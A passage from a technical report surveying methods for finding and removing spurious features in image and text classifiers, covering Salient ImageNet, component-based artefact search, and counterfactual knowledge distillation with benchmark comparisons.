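The third step corresponds to showing an image classifier cages without white sharks. After the fourth, the program measures

Δp = p(label | rewritten text) − p(label | original text)

and counts the pattern as used by the classifier if Δp is clearly negative on average.

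The procedure was applied to two language models trained on MNLI, and it confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, which did not respond to the patterns associated with contradiction that BERT used. Models trained on the same data can therefore rely on different spurious features, so an auditor has to test the specific model being audited. On a sentiment task, the procedure confirmed no patterns.

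When a text contains several suspected patterns, the language model normally removes them together. This weakens the causal claim, because a change credited to one pattern may come from another. For a collection of online comments, the researchers also ran a stricter version of the test that removed one pattern and kept the others.

### Screening whole classes

UNMASK generates its own list of suspected artefacts from training examples. Two projects did something similar for ImageNet, using a robust classifier to find what the training images of each class have in common.

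In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) started from the 2,048 activations in the last layer before the class scores and selected five for each class. They averaged each activation over the pictures that the classifier assigned to the class, multiplied the average by the activation's weight for that class, and took the five with the highest products. Five crowd workers then judged whether each selected activation represented the object itself, a separate object or the background. The workers saw the five pictures that activated it most, heatmaps, and versions of the pictures altered to activate it more.

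This produced 1,160 activations across 232 classes. A majority of workers judged 160 of them to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious activation. The researchers then used the activations to mark the same features in more pictures, for a total of 52,521. Workers also compared the pictures with the highest and lowest activations for each spurious feature, and a majority saw the same feature in both for 152 of the 160.

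Singla and Feizi added random noise to the marked regions to test whether classifiers used these features. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of pictures of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any part of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. This is strong evidence that the classifier needs the water to recognise a drake. It does not show that the classifier would label a pond without ducks "drake", the kind of mistake that the shark cage is supposed to cause.

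Neuhaus and colleagues tested for that mistake directly. They also used a different way of finding suspects. For each training picture of class k, they list the contribution of every activation to the class score:

ψ_k(x) = (w_k1 · φ_1(x), w_k2 · φ_2(x), …)

They subtract the class average and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these lists vary most. If v_l is such a direction, its contribution to the class score is

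α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) · ⟨ψ_k(x) − average, v_l⟩

Adding up these contributions and a constant gives the class score again.

The two-feature example shows why variation can reveal an artefact that an average misses. Suppose every white-shark picture shows a complete shark and 30% also show a complete cage. The shark contributes 2 points to every picture. The cage contributes 3 points to the pictures that show it and 0 to the rest, an average of 0.9. A ranking by average contribution puts the shark first, but all the variation comes from the cage, so the first component is the cage. In a real network with thousands of activations, an artefact in a minority of the pictures might not rank in the top five by average contribution. The bird feeder is fully visible in 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird pictures and partly visible in another 15%, but it was not among the top five activations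 that Singla and Feizi's method selected for that class.

For every class, the researchers took the 128 components with the most variation. Starting from a plain grey picture, they changed the pixels to raise each component, and kept the ten resulting images that the classifier most confidently assigned to the class. A person then looked for images that mainly showed something other than the object. This review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000, and a second person checked the suspected features. This is how the researchers found the 322 features mentioned at the start of this report.

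### Photographs of the artefact alone

Neuhaus and colleagues ranked millions of public photographs by α_l to find ones that showed each artefact without the object, and two people picked out suitable ones. They accepted a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers assigned it to the affected class. Because the dataset includes only misclassified photographs, it can't show how often a bird feeder causes a mistake.

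A smaller check avoids that problem. The researchers collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, canals with buildings, and American flags, without using a classifier to choose them. The robust classifier labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the canal scenes "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". The samples are small, but they are the most direct evidence in this section that an artefact alone can produce the class label.

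The researchers then removed the positive contributions of the spurious components from the class scores:

new score = f_k(x) − Σ_l max(α_l(x), 0)

where the sum covers only the components that people had marked as spurious. The mistakes fell to three, four and none. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%. This supports the claim that these particular components caused many of the mistakes.

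The larger collection is still useful for comparing classifiers. A classifier should give a real photograph of a hummingbird a higher "hummingbird" probability than a photograph of a feeder. The robust ResNet-50 had an average AUC of 0.630 on this test over 100 classes, and the best ImageNet classifiers of the time reached about 0.92. A classifier with a high AUC can still have a serious fault, because AUC only measures how the probabilities compare. One classifier had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill" but still labelled more than 70% of the pictures of handwriting "quill".

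### What a search through the training pictures adds

Neither project compared its results with counterfactuals, but the methods can miss different artefacts. A counterfactual search finds the change that most easily raises the class score from one starting picture. In the version of the example where the cage has no effect until half of it is present, a search that started from the reef added only a shark. Component analysis of the white-shark pictures would still find the cage, because the complete cages in those pictures are already past the threshold. It also produces ten candidates per class, so an artefact can appear without being the strongest feature.

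This method requires white-shark pictures. With only coral-reef pictures, s and c are both zero in every picture, so nothing varies and there is no component to find. Pictures of other classes might work if some contained cages, since the auditor could weight their activations for "white shark" and look for variation in the same way. Neither project tried this.

Both methods also depend on a person recognising the feature. Singla and Feizi warn that their approach may fail for signals with no clear location, such as gender. A colour cast over a whole radiograph would probably be just as difficult.

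### A teacher who judges the counterfactuals

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) combines finding a fault with repairing it. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) first make a counterfactual for each training picture. A teacher, either a person or another program, then judges whether the feature that defines the class has changed. If it hasn't, they add the counterfactual to the training data under the original label and retrain the classifier. For example, if the classifier labelled a reef with bars "white shark", they would add that picture to the training data as "coral reef".

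The teacher only has to notice that the picture still shows a reef, and doesn't have to name the artefact. The researchers measure progress by the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as real changes of class, because held-out pictures usually contain the same correlation.

CFKD was tested on five datasets. Four had 1,000 pictures each and a correlation setting of 0.96, where 1 allows no exceptions in the training data. The fifth had 1,507 pictures of follicles from rat ovaries, in which the follicle's size was a misleading clue to its stage of development. The score is the average accuracy over four groups: each class with and without the artefact. A classifier that relies only on the artefact gets two groups right and two wrong, so it scores 50%.

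| Dataset | Original classifier | Group DRO | DFR | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1% | 61.3% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smile and copyright tag | 51.3% | 56.3% | 53.0% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair and gender | 72.7% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tissue and hospital | 55.3% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | 65.9% | 79.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

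Group DRO concentrates training on the groups with the most errors. DFR retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of pictures from each group. RR-ClArC finds the direction in the activations that represents the artefact and penalises the classifier's sensitivity to that direction.

CFKD did best on four of the five datasets, even though the other three methods received perfect labels showing which pictures contained the artefact and CFKD received none. But in most of the experiments its teacher was a network trained on additional data without the spurious correlation, and anyone who has such a network could use it instead of the faulty one. A human teacher also improved the classifier, though only in a test on the artificial Square pictures. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to guessing, so the gains came from the teacher's judgements and not just from having more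 pictures.

CFKD depends on good counterfactuals, because the teacher can't reject an artefact that the generator can't produce. On the tissue samples, CFKD scored 78.7% with SCE, the generator-based method described earlier. With three older methods it scored between 48.4% and 55.3%, no better than the original classifier.

### When there are few exceptions or none

Most repair methods learn from exceptions, which are pictures that break the correlation, such as a cage without a white shark. DFR retrains on equal numbers of pictures from every group, so if the smallest of four groups has ten, it can use only 40. If a group is empty, DFR and Group DRO cannot run. The ClArC methods need at least one class that has pictures both with and without the artefact.

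CFKD can generate the missing images itself. Bender and colleagues report that it still worked on the Square and copyright-tag datasets when the training data contained no exceptions to the link between artefact and class. An auditor who has images of reefs without cages and sharks with cages is in a similar position, although in these experiments both classes were available for retraining.

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared the same four repair methods, and an older method related to RR-ClArC, under similarly difficult conditions: scarce data, a very strong spurious correlation, and validation images that also contained it. They found that explanation-based methods generally did better than Group DRO and DFR, and that CFKD improved performance most consistently. Both researchers also worked on the 2025 CFKD paper, so an independent comparison would still be valuable.

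Their study also tested whether SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps, could replace hand-made group labels. They ran the methods that need such labels once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. SpRAy had trouble with complex features and with very small groups, the conditions in which an auditor would most want an automatic method.

The shortage of exceptions also makes it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Each method has settings that people normally choose by testing on validation pictures. Delzer and Bender found this unreliable when those pictures included only a handful of exceptions. With ten photographs of empty cages, for example, a single changed answer would move the measured accuracy on that group by ten percentage points.
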